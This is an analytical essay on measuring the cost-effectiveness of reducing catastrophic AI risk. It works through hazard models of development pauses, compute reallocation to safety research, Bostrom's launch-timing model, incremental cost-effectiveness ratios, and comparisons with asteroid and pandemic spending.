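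The guess is easiest to see when someone judges a single policy. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses such a judgement to calculate how productive safety research would have to be. Gan starts from Lifland and colleagues' figures of 75% and 40%, and treats the 40% as the result of pausing AI development for 12 months at the start of the takeoff.

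The calculation uses the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. Going the other way:

- At full speed, a probability of 75% means a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.75) = 1.39.
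- With the pause, a probability of 40% means a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.40) = 0.51.
- The pause therefore removes 1 − 0.51 ÷ 1.39 = 63% of the cumulative hazard.

The probability itself falls by less, from 75% to 40%, or 47%. When the risk is very high, a world that escapes one disaster often meets another soon afterwards, so part of the reduction in hazard is wasted. A cut in hazard is also easier to apply to a different baseline. If the pause removed 63% of the hazard whatever the starting risk, it would have these effects:

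| Risk at full speed | Risk with the pause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 points |

The same policy is worth more than ten times as much to someone who puts the baseline probability of catastrophe at 75% as to someone who puts it at 5%. The assumption of a constant 63% is also doubtful. A person might give a low baseline because they think alignment is easy and developers will solve it in time, in which case an extra year would achieve little.

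Gan then asks what safety researchers must accomplish during the pause to produce that result. In the model, research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. If each month of research removes 8.3% of later hazard, 12 months leave about 36% of it, reducing it from 1.39 to 0.49. The AI systems already in use remain slightly dangerous during the pause and add 0.02, bringing the total to 0.51, which gives a 40% risk.

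Gan chose 8.3% because it gives 40%, and says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. Gan also notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

### How firm is the judgement?

Lifland and colleagues offered their two percentages "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. Their 40% applied to a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this system as a 12-month pause and acknowledges that doing so is an assumption.

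Later work from the same group is more pessimistic about both policies. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that companies will be under heavy pressure to continue. Westover expects realistic attempts at safety-case-based pacing to let companies continue dangerously, but with approval. The 40% estimate was based on the assumption that governments would implement the policy well.

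Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable would delay the takeoff by about a year, which they call "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". If "most likely" means more likely than not, they put the risk after a year's delay above 50%, rather than at 40%. Both figures can be right because they concern different policies. Lifland and colleagues had warned that a constant limit on computing power gains most of its time early in the takeoff, when time is less valuable.

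The result of Gan's equation depends heavily on this judgement. If a year's pause left a risk of 50%, each month of research would remove about 5.8% of later hazard instead of 8.3%. If it left a risk of 60%, each month would remove about 3.6%. All three answers seem defensible, but the highest resulting estimate of safety research's productivity is more than twice the lowest.

Whether a government can limit both risk and delay could depend on how productive safety research is. Gan considers a government that promises to keep the hazard below about 1.6% a month for each company and to delay no new capability by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no policy can meet both limits, even one that puts all computing power into safety research.

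### What does a six-week delay achieve?

For a real policy, the analyst also has to estimate how much extra time it provides. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it was postponing the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

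Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the takeoff, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week postponement because it applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next.

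Gan's figures allow a rough conversion to risk. Two to three days is at most a tenth of a month. If safety researchers used that time as productively as Gan assumes, they would remove less than 1% of later hazard. The risk in a full-speed takeoff would then fall from 75% to between 74.7% and 74.8%, a reduction of 20 to 30 basis points. If the full-speed risk were 10%, the reduction would be 5 to 8 basis points. Mistakenly counting the whole six weeks as extra time would give a reduction of about 4 percentage points from the 75% baseline, which is more than ten times too large.

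Even 20 basis points would be a remarkably large effect for a short delay by one company, so the result deserves suspicion. The calculation multiplies a modelled delay by a productivity that nobody has measured, and applies the product to a risk that Lifland and colleagues gave as an example. It also assumes that safety researchers can use a few scattered days well. The comparison between six weeks and three days is more reliable than the basis points because it depends on how AI research works, not on how dangerous AI is.

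### How safety work could raise the risk

New drugs can harm patients, and trials count the harm along with the benefit. Safety work could also backfire, in several ways.

The most familiar worry is that research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Defenders reply that companies would soon have found the technique anyway, and that safety researchers needed it to study realistic systems. How much harm the alignment work did depends on how much sooner the technique arrived because of it, which nobody can check.

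Lifland and colleagues include this kind of spillover in their plans. They consider a rule that would reserve 25% of a company's computing power for safety research and leave 5% for making AI more capable. They assume the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research, so the effective amount of capability research would double. They would require companies to publish the safety results, partly so that no company has a private reason to disguise capability research as safety research.

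Delay carries its own risk, which depends heavily on when it happens. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. Slower development leaves the danger of building unchanged but adds months of exposure to models already in use. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start of the takeoff adds only 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, because the first models are fairly safe. By the end, keeping the strongest model in use adds about 0.6 a month, more than the total hazard of 0.51 that remains after an early pause.

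A pause could also let a less careful competitor take the lead. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which they consider enough time for a useful pause. They worry more that unused computing power could pile up during a long international agreement, and that the takeoff could then be very fast if the agreement collapsed.

Safety work can also reassure people who ought to be worried. A weak test that a dangerous model passes may be worse than no test if the developer would otherwise have been more cautious.

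### Putting harm into the calculation

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, included the possibility of harm in its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. By default, the model assumes that an alignment project costing billions of dollars has a 2.7% chance of having any effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being helpful and a 30% chance of being harmful.

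A 97.3% chance that billions of dollars achieve nothing is plausible, because the project matters only if alignment is too hard for developers to manage without it but not so hard that the money isn't enough. Even then, companies or governments have to adopt its results.

If a successful project lowers catastrophic risk by 100 basis points, the expected reduction after accounting for possible harm is 0.027 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × the size of the harm) basis points.

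| Increase in risk if the project backfires | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| 0 (the project merely fails) | 1.89 basis points |
| 30 basis points | 1.65 basis points |
| 100 basis points | 1.08 basis points |
| 233 basis points | 0 |
| 300 basis points | −0.54 basis points |

In the model's default settings, the harm is 30% as large as the benefit, which lowers the expected effect by only 13%. If the harm is as large as the benefit, the expected effect falls by 43%. If the harm is more than 2⅓ times as large, the project does more harm than good on average, even though it is still more than twice as likely to help as to hurt.

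The 97.3% does not affect whether the project does more good than harm in expectation. It reduces the expected benefit and harm by the same proportion, so changing it to 50% would make the result much larger but leave its sign the same. The sign depends only on the relative probabilities and sizes of the benefit and the harm. These inputs deserve the most attention, but the 70% and 30% are defaults that users of the model can change, and Rethink Priorities does not claim to have measured them.

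Rethink Priorities also found that its model's answer was unstable when it included the distant future. The model averages the results of 150,000 simulated futures, but this average switched between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next and stabilized only after billions of runs.

The default inputs help explain why. Of 150,000 runs, the project has some effect in about 4,050, of which 2,835 are helpful and 1,215 harmful. But changing the risk by 100 basis points alters the outcome in only one in a hundred of those runs. If help and harm are the same size, the project prevents a catastrophe in about 28 runs and causes one in about 12. The average then depends on how long humanity survives and how far it spreads through space in those 40 runs, so a single harmful run with an enormous future can outweigh all 28 successes.

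More computing power can fix that instability but not a mistake in the inputs. The model draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that an overlooked correlation between two of them could reverse the result. If alignment projects were more likely to backfire in the same futures in which humanity would have spread quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative.

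## What does lowering the risk cost, beyond the money spent?

A grant to an alignment researcher costs the funder money. A law that made AI companies pause would cost the government little more than inspectors' salaries, but everyone who would have used the better models would have to wait for them. An analyst who counted only public spending would leave out the effects of that delay and conclude that the pause cost almost nothing.

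Health economists deal with this by stating whose costs they count, called the "perspective" of an analysis. The payer's perspective includes only the health system's own spending, while society's perspective includes costs and savings to anyone. Suppose patients who take the hypothetical cancer drug earn an extra £6,000 each because they can return to work. The ICER is still £32,000 per QALY for the NHS, but for society it is (£24,000 − £6,000) ÷ 0.75 = £24,000 per QALY.

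NICE's rule of ignoring patients' earnings suits a fixed health budget, because one patient's wages do not pay for another patient's care. An AI regulator that took the same payer's perspective would leave out most of the cost of regulation, which falls outside its budget.

### Paying for safety with computing power

Gan's November 2026 paper on computing power is a cost-effectiveness analysis, though it isn't called one. The outcome is the probability of catastrophe, the cost is the services that customers lose, and a regulator limits that cost as a health system limits its budget.

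In Gan's model, a leading AI company initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research (making stronger models), 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The model again starts from an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk at full speed. Any extra computing power for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research.

Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the computing power customers get, so the first cuts reduce that value least. If customers' share of computing power falls from 45% to 35.23% and the difference goes to safety research, they lose 1 − √(0.3523 ÷ 0.45) = 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth. Safety research then gets nearly three times its original share, and the risk falls from 75% to 58%.

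Timing safety research better lowers the risk to 51% at the same cost. The company starts by devoting more than a third of its computing power to safety research and reduces this to 5% by the time its models are halfway to the end of the takeoff. Early safety research is more cost-effective because it reduces all later hazard, and because customers give up less when models are weaker and computing power is scarcer.

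If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Gan also reports results for lower starting risks, where lowering the risk by one percentage point requires giving up much more. In this table, a day of services means an average day's services during the takeoff.

| Risk at full speed | Risk with early safety research | Reduction | Services lost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
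| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 points | 2.6 days |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 points | 5.6 days |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points | 13 days |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points | 26 days |

As the regulator lowers the risk further, each percentage point of reduction also requires giving up more services. If the risk starts at 75%, giving up 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% lowers it to 36% instead of 51%, at 8.4 days per extra percentage point. Giving up 69.1% lowers it only to 30%, at 32 days per extra percentage point. If the regulator can also slow capability research, giving up 69.1% of services lowers the risk to 21%.

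### Should customers or capability research pay?

Computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers means people get less service during the takeoff, but every new capability still arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share of computing power but wait longer for better models. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives, although it also prolongs the world's exposure to the models already in use. On balance, a unit of computing power taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

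Whether this option also takes less service away from customers depends on what happens after the takeoff, when the company no longer needs capability research and half its computing power becomes free. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot when the takeoff ends later. They lose much less from the delay if they can use none of it. Gan compares the options when safety already gets 14.77% of computing power. Moving one more percentage point into safety has these effects, with services measured on Gan's index.

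| Who gives up the computing power | Cumulative hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed power | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking computing power from customers loses less than taking it from the other source in the first case for capability research, and loses more in the second. The two losses are equal if customers can use 63.5% of all computing power after the takeoff.

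The answer also depends on what share of computing power capability research starts with. Taking one percentage point from a large share slows progress less than taking it from a small one. If research starts with more than 64%, taking computing power from research loses less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use later. If it starts with less than 42%, the reverse is true. Gan points out that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That favours slowing capability research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025.

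Several other changes would favour taking computing power from capability research:

- Customers' losses grow faster than the square-root formula implies as their share shrinks.
- Most safety learning needs time more than it needs dedicated computing power.
- The regulator is willing to give up more than about 30% of services, at which point customers have little left to spare.

If safety research is very unproductive, extra time achieves less and customers become the better source. The length of the takeoff hardly matters.

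Gan does not present these scenario results as estimates of real risk. They use the same illustrative figures, 75% and 40%, as Gan's calculation for a pause. The scenario also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant-share policy that reduces services by 11.5% leaves the risk at 99%. The break-even share is more robust than the risk figures, since it stays at 63.5% whether the risk at full speed is 75% or 5%.

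Gan's index of services isn't measured in dollars, but Anthropic's spending gives a sense of scale. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing power and related infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Moving another 9.8% of that into safety would take about $540 million a quarter away from other uses. Customers might value the services they lost at more than those services cost to provide.

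### Counting delay in lives

Advanced AI could have medical benefits, and if it does, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to count these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He leaves out future generations and assumes that a successful launch would lead to treatments that stop ageing.

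The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. If people face a constant yearly chance of death *m*, they live another 1/*m* years on average. If each year has quality *q*, those years are worth *q*/*m* QALYs. Let *m*₀ and *q*₀ be the values without superintelligence, *m*₁ and *q*₁ the values after a successful launch, and *x* the chance that the launch kills everyone.

- Never launching gives each person *q*₀/*m*₀ QALYs.
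- Launching now gives (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁.
- Launching is therefore better if *x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. He gets 1,400 by assuming that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. If life is equally good either way, launching it is better whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

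That result depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The result also depends on there being only two choices, building superintelligence or never building it, but few people who want to delay superintelligence want to rule it out forever.

### How long is it worth waiting?

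Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Another year of waiting removes some of the risk, but some people who would have benefited from an earlier launch die in the meantime. If *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, so that *r* is 0.105. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little, so it is best to launch immediately. If it falls by half each year, the best wait is 3.9 years. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

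Discounting can push the date either way. For the same example, the formulas in Bostrom's appendices give these results:

| Yearly discount rate | Life after launch is as good as now | Life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 9.2 years |
| 3% | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |

If life after the launch is longer but no better, most of the benefit comes centuries later, and discounting shrinks it. The next few decades, which a catastrophe would take away, still count for a lot, so more caution is justified. If life after the launch is also much better, each year of waiting delays an improvement that people could enjoy straight away, and a higher discount rate makes that delay matter more.

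In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system they can study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. The best plan is then often to build such a system quickly and pause for a few months to a few years before fully deploying it. Bostrom also notes that old or sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people.

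The model exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It uses a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. That rate is 2.5% a year, or 200 million deaths among 8 billion people. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. At that rate, the best time to launch in the example would be after about 20 years, when the risk reached about 6%. The best time is actually somewhat sooner, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it is still well over 9.4 years away.

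The real death rate also gives a simple way to compare delay with risk. If superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, which equals the expected deaths from 78 basis points of extinction risk. Anthropic's six-week postponement may delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and the deaths from that delay would be equivalent to at most about 0.6 basis points of extinction risk. The rough estimate of the postponement's benefit in the previous section was 5 to 8 basis points, even with a baseline risk of only 10%.

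### Objections to Bostrom's model

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to counting only people alive now, and to counting their wellbeing while mostly ignoring what they want. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what risk of human extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject the question and few would answer even 1%. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

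Even a modest concern for future generations would justify a longer wait. One commenter on the paper suggested modelling people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the example with a 50% starting risk, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk would by then be about 6%.

Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. That averages 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years per person, compared with 40 years without the launch, so the simple model favours it. Most people would find this abhorrent. The problem arises because the model adds up life-years without regard to who gets them. QALYs are normally added up the same way, but the problem matters far more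 here than in a comparison of two cancer drugs.

Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this perspective as the whole of ethics, but that it is useful to work out what one plausible part of a moral view implies. He argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He also said that people's concern for their children favours waiting, but that their concern for their parents roughly balances this. Some critics wanted more attention to other ways of extending life, and he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

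Bostrom has shown that delay harms people alive now, but a government could not reasonably accept the 97% risk on their behalf, because many of them care about more than how long they live. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Growth against extinction

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs extinction risk against economic growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from extinction then equals the gain in consumption.

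Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, puts the current figure for the United States at about six times. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption means less to them and staying alive means more. How fast it rises makes an enormous difference:

| Benefit of each further doubling of consumption | Use AI for | Total risk of extinction |
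|---|---|---|
| The same as the previous doubling | 40 years | 33% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling | 4.5 years | 4% |

In Jones's model, longer lives don't lose value in the same way, because lives saved and lives risked are measured in the same units. This helps explain why Bostrom, who assumes very large gains in life expectancy, can justify much higher risks.

Houlden also used the model to study a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the value of extra consumption and the discount rate, the pause raised the value of the future by as much as 3.3% or lowered it by around 0.4%.

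### Which costs can a funder ignore?

Analysts can usually ignore lost services and delayed benefits when evaluating a small grant for alignment research, but they need to include them for a national policy, where they may be almost the entire cost.

| Cost | Grant for alignment research | Law that moves computing power into safety | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent by the funder or government | Nearly the whole cost | Small | Small |
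| Services that customers lose now | Negligible | The main cost if customers give up computing power | Depends on whether companies can keep selling existing models |
| Later arrival of better models and their benefits | Negligible, unless the research slows AI development | The main cost if capability research gives it up | The main cost |

An analysis of the grant can leave out these costs because paying a researcher does not take services from anyone or delay a new model. The grant's small size would not be enough to justify leaving them out. If superintelligence would prevent every death, delaying it by one minute would allow about 118 deaths, a loss of more than $1 billion at $10 million per life. A $1 million grant to campaign for a pause may therefore have a social cost far above $1 million. The funder should multiply both the full cost of the pause and its reduction in risk by the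 chance that the grant brings the pause about.

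## Can a cost-effectiveness ratio be calculated, and what should it be compared with?

Once an analyst has estimated a cost and an effect, they can calculate the ratio by dividing the cost by the effect. It is harder to choose the right comparison and to decide how high a ratio to accept.

Suppose a funder is planning an alignment research institute and can build it in one of three sizes. All the numbers are invented.

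| Option | Cost | Reduction in risk | Cost per basis point, against doing nothing | Cost per extra basis point, against the next smaller option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (small) | $100 million | 1 basis point | $100 million | $100 million |
| B (medium) | $300 million | 2 basis points | $150 million | $200 million |
| C (large) | $550 million | 4 basis points | $137.5 million | $125 million |

The last column gives the ICERs. Moving from A to B costs $200 million for one more basis point, while moving from B to C costs $125 million per basis point for two more. A funder willing to pay $200 million for B's extra basis point should also be willing to pay $125 million each for C's, so B is not the best choice at any threshold.

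Health economists call this extended dominance. Neither A nor C beats B on both cost and effect, but a mixture of them does. A funder who chose at random, with a one-in-three chance of picking C and a two-in-three chance of picking A, would on average spend $250 million and lower the risk by 2 basis points. B lowers the risk by the same amount but costs $300 million.

With B eliminated, the analyst compares C with A. C costs $450 million more and reduces risk by 3 more basis points, which is $150 million per extra basis point. The funder should build nothing if the threshold is below $100 million per basis point, A if it is between $100 million and $150 million, and C if it is above $150 million. A funder with a threshold of $140 million who compared C only with doing nothing would get a ratio of $137.5 million and wrongly choose C.

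This reasoning assumes that the funder can use leftover money well. If the budget is exactly $300 million, the funder can't afford C, and B lowers the risk more than A does. A is better only if the remaining $200 million can lower the risk by more than one basis point somewhere else.

Ratios can also mislead when a project might do harm. A project that costs $100 million and raises the risk by one basis point has a ratio of −$100 million per basis point, and so does a project that saves $100 million and lowers the risk by one basis point. Analysts avoid this by calculating net benefit, which is the reduction in risk multiplied by the threshold, minus the cost. At a threshold of $150 million per basis point, the harmful project has a net benefit of −$250 million and the helpful one has +$250 million.

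### From basis points to life-years

If reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 32 million expected life-years, option A costs about $3 per life-year, and moving from A to C costs about $4.70 per additional life-year. For comparison, NICE accepts up to £35,000 per QALY.

Those low figures depend on an effect that nobody has measured. If A lowers the risk by less than the funder thinks, the cost per life-year rises in proportion.

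| Reduction in risk from A | Cost per basis point | Cost per expected life saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | $100 million | $125 | $3 |
| 0.1 | $1 billion | $1,250 | $31 |
| 0.01 | $10 billion | $12,500 | $310 |
| 0.001 | $100 billion | $125,000 | $3,100 |

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and most of those saved are young children. If each child lives another 60 years, the cost is about $80 per life-year. A costs less per life-year than these charities if it lowers the risk by one basis point, but more if it lowers the risk by only a hundredth of a basis point. Even if it lowered the risk by a thousandth of a basis point, A would cost far less per life-year than many drugs that the NHS buys.

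### The average dollar and the next dollar

Dividing a field's total achievements by its total cost gives the average effect of each dollar spent, but a funder needs to know the marginal effect, which is what an additional dollar would achieve. The next researcher funded may achieve less than the average researcher so far, because earlier funders have already paid for the most promising work.

Preparing for a disaster that cuts off electricity, such as an extreme solar storm, shows how large the difference can be. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares such preparation with AI safety research. It assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total spending achieves the same amount, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending so far.

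Less than $100,000 had gone into this preparation, and one version of the plan would cost $30 million. The 100,000th dollar would then achieve 300 times as much as the 30 millionth and about 50 times as much as the average dollar. The average dollar would achieve about six times as much as the 30 millionth.

The comparison with AI safety therefore depends on which dollar of preparation spending the analyst considers. In a second version of the model, which used Sandberg's own inputs and a $50 million plan, the next dollar spent on preparation was 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety research, based on mean estimates, but the last dollar of the plan was only a twentieth as cost-effective as that research. The comparison was with AI safety research after $3 billion of spending, when the easiest gains would already have been made. The authors do research on preparing for such disasters, so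 their inputs call for some caution.

Nobody has shown that AI safety has logarithmic returns. Some projects achieve little until they reach a certain size, so the next dollar can be worth more than the last one, as it is between B and C. The value of the next dollar may also depend on timing. The Global Priorities Project set out to model this for AI safety. It expected direct safety work to be better if human-level AI was coming soon, and theory and capacity-building to be better if it was further away.

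### Projects that depend on other people

Another funder might pay for a project if the first does not, so "doing nothing" is rarely a fair description of what happens without a grant. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) describes a game of chicken that can follow between two funders with the same favourite project but different second choices. If one waits, the other pays for the favourite, and the one who waited can spend the money on its own second choice. The real effect of paying for the favourite is then that the other funder's second choice gets money instead of the payer's own.

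Some projects also work only in combination. Suppose a $50 million project develops a reliable test for dangerous AI models, and a $50 million campaign wins a law that makes companies use it. Neither lowers the risk alone, but together they lower it by one basis point. The researchers and the campaigners can each truthfully say that the reduction wouldn't have happened without them. If both claim the whole basis point, each project appears to cost $50 million per basis point, and together they appear to have achieved two basis points instead of one.

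Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve the double counting. The analyst takes every order in which the projects could arrive and averages what each project adds across those orders. The test adds nothing if it comes first and one basis point if it comes second, so its Shapley value is half a basis point. The law has the same Shapley value, and each project costs $100 million per basis point.

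NunoSempere thinks exact Shapley values are impossible to calculate for existential risk, because they require knowing what would have happened under many different combinations of contributors. As a rough substitute, the post suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires.

Shapley values are a fair way to share credit, but they can mislead a funder who is deciding what to fund next. If the law has already passed, funding the test reduces risk by a full basis point for $50 million. If neither the law nor the test exists yet, the funder should evaluate them as a single $100 million package. Health economists likewise treat a combination of drugs that work better together as a separate option.

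### Precedents from asteroids and pandemics

Researchers calculated cost-effectiveness ratios for other extinction risks before they did so for AI. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated that finding and deflecting asteroids large enough to cause extinction would cost about $2.50 per life-year saved.

That figure includes future generations, on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years. People alive today have about 1/50,000 as many life-years left, so counting only them would raise the cost to roughly $125,000 per life-year.

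Asteroids are the best case for this kind of analysis, because astronomers can count them and geologists can date past impacts. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, used actual spending. Astronomers have spent about $600 million and tracked more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Before they started, the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide was about 1 in 5,000 per century. Newberry assumes that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early detection gives a 1-in-20 chance of preventing those deaths:

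1.9 billion × 1/5,000 × 1/20 = 19,000 expected lives saved, at about $31,600 each

Further searching would be much less cost-effective. The astronomers' results have lowered the estimated risk from asteroids of this size to about 1 in 120,000, or 16,000 expected deaths. Newberry estimates that removing the remaining risk would cost $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life. But this second calculation leaves out the 1-in-20 chance that detection helps. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, nearly 50 times the average for the searching done so far.

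Engineered pandemics are a closer comparison to AI, since there is no record of past extinctions to draw on. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They assumed this would remove 1% of the extinction risk from biological weapons, and estimated that risk in three ways.

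| How they estimated the risk | Cost per life-year, counting all future generations | Cost per life-year, with later years discounted by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of participants at a 2008 conference | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Risk assessment of research on pandemic pathogens | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Extrapolation from deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

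The 5% discount rate removes nearly all the value of future generations. At that rate, the project can match the cost-effectiveness of ordinary healthcare only if the risk is as high as the conference survey estimated.

How cost-effective a project looks can depend greatly on the unit. If extinction risk is 2%, the top of the survey's range, a project that removes 1% of that risk lowers it by 2 basis points. The project then costs $125 billion per basis point, or 13 cents per life-year if all future generations are included.

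### Published estimates for AI

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) examines whether lowering extinction risk is worthwhile for the sake of people already alive. Lewis's estimate covers all extinction risks and borrows from Millett and Snyder-Beattie the idea that a large project might remove 1% of the risk. Comments on Lewis's post describe two other calculations. The Causal Networks Model, built at the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated what researchers could achieve. The Oxford Prioritisation Project calculated how much a grant would have to lower the risk to match a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets.

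A more recent post, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), includes a calculator. Its writer used an AI model to help draft the post. AI Impacts' undated estimate, *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, used asteroids and climate change as proxies for AI.

The last column of this table converts every result to the same unit.

| Source | Main assumptions | Published result | Cost per basis point |
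|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Networks Model, 2017 | 10,000 researchers working for 10 years, at £50,000 a year each, lower the risk from 7% to 6% | £2 per QALY | £50 million |
| Lewis, 2018 | Extinction risk is 1% this century; $1 billion a year removes 1% of it; 7.6 billion people have 32.5 years left | $9,200 per life-year on average (range $1,500 to $26,000) | $100 billion |
| Oxford Prioritisation Project, by 2018 | Counts lives, not life-years | £10,000 must lower the risk by 4 × 10⁻⁸% to match bed nets | £2.5 billion (a break-even point, not an estimate) |
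| Denkenberger and colleagues, 2021 | AI safety has already received $3 billion; returns are logarithmic | $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved | $20 million to $12.5 billion |
| NunoSempere, posted 2026 but written years earlier | The AI safety field's size, cost and total effect | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point | The same |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, 2026 | One more early-career researcher | Equivalent to donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's charities | About $200 million, if the researcher costs $150,000 a year and "a few" means three |
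| AI Impacts, undated | AI risk costs as much to reduce as asteroid or climate risk | $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year, from 2015 to 2100 | $95 billion to $300 trillion in total |

The estimates disagree mainly about how much the money achieves. Lewis's cost per basis point of risk reduction is more than a thousand times that of the Causal Networks Model, though both estimates are based on about 245 billion life-years or QALYs at stake. One of the model's builders later said that its effect size was just a number that sounded reasonable, and that the true cost was probably 10 to 100 times higher.

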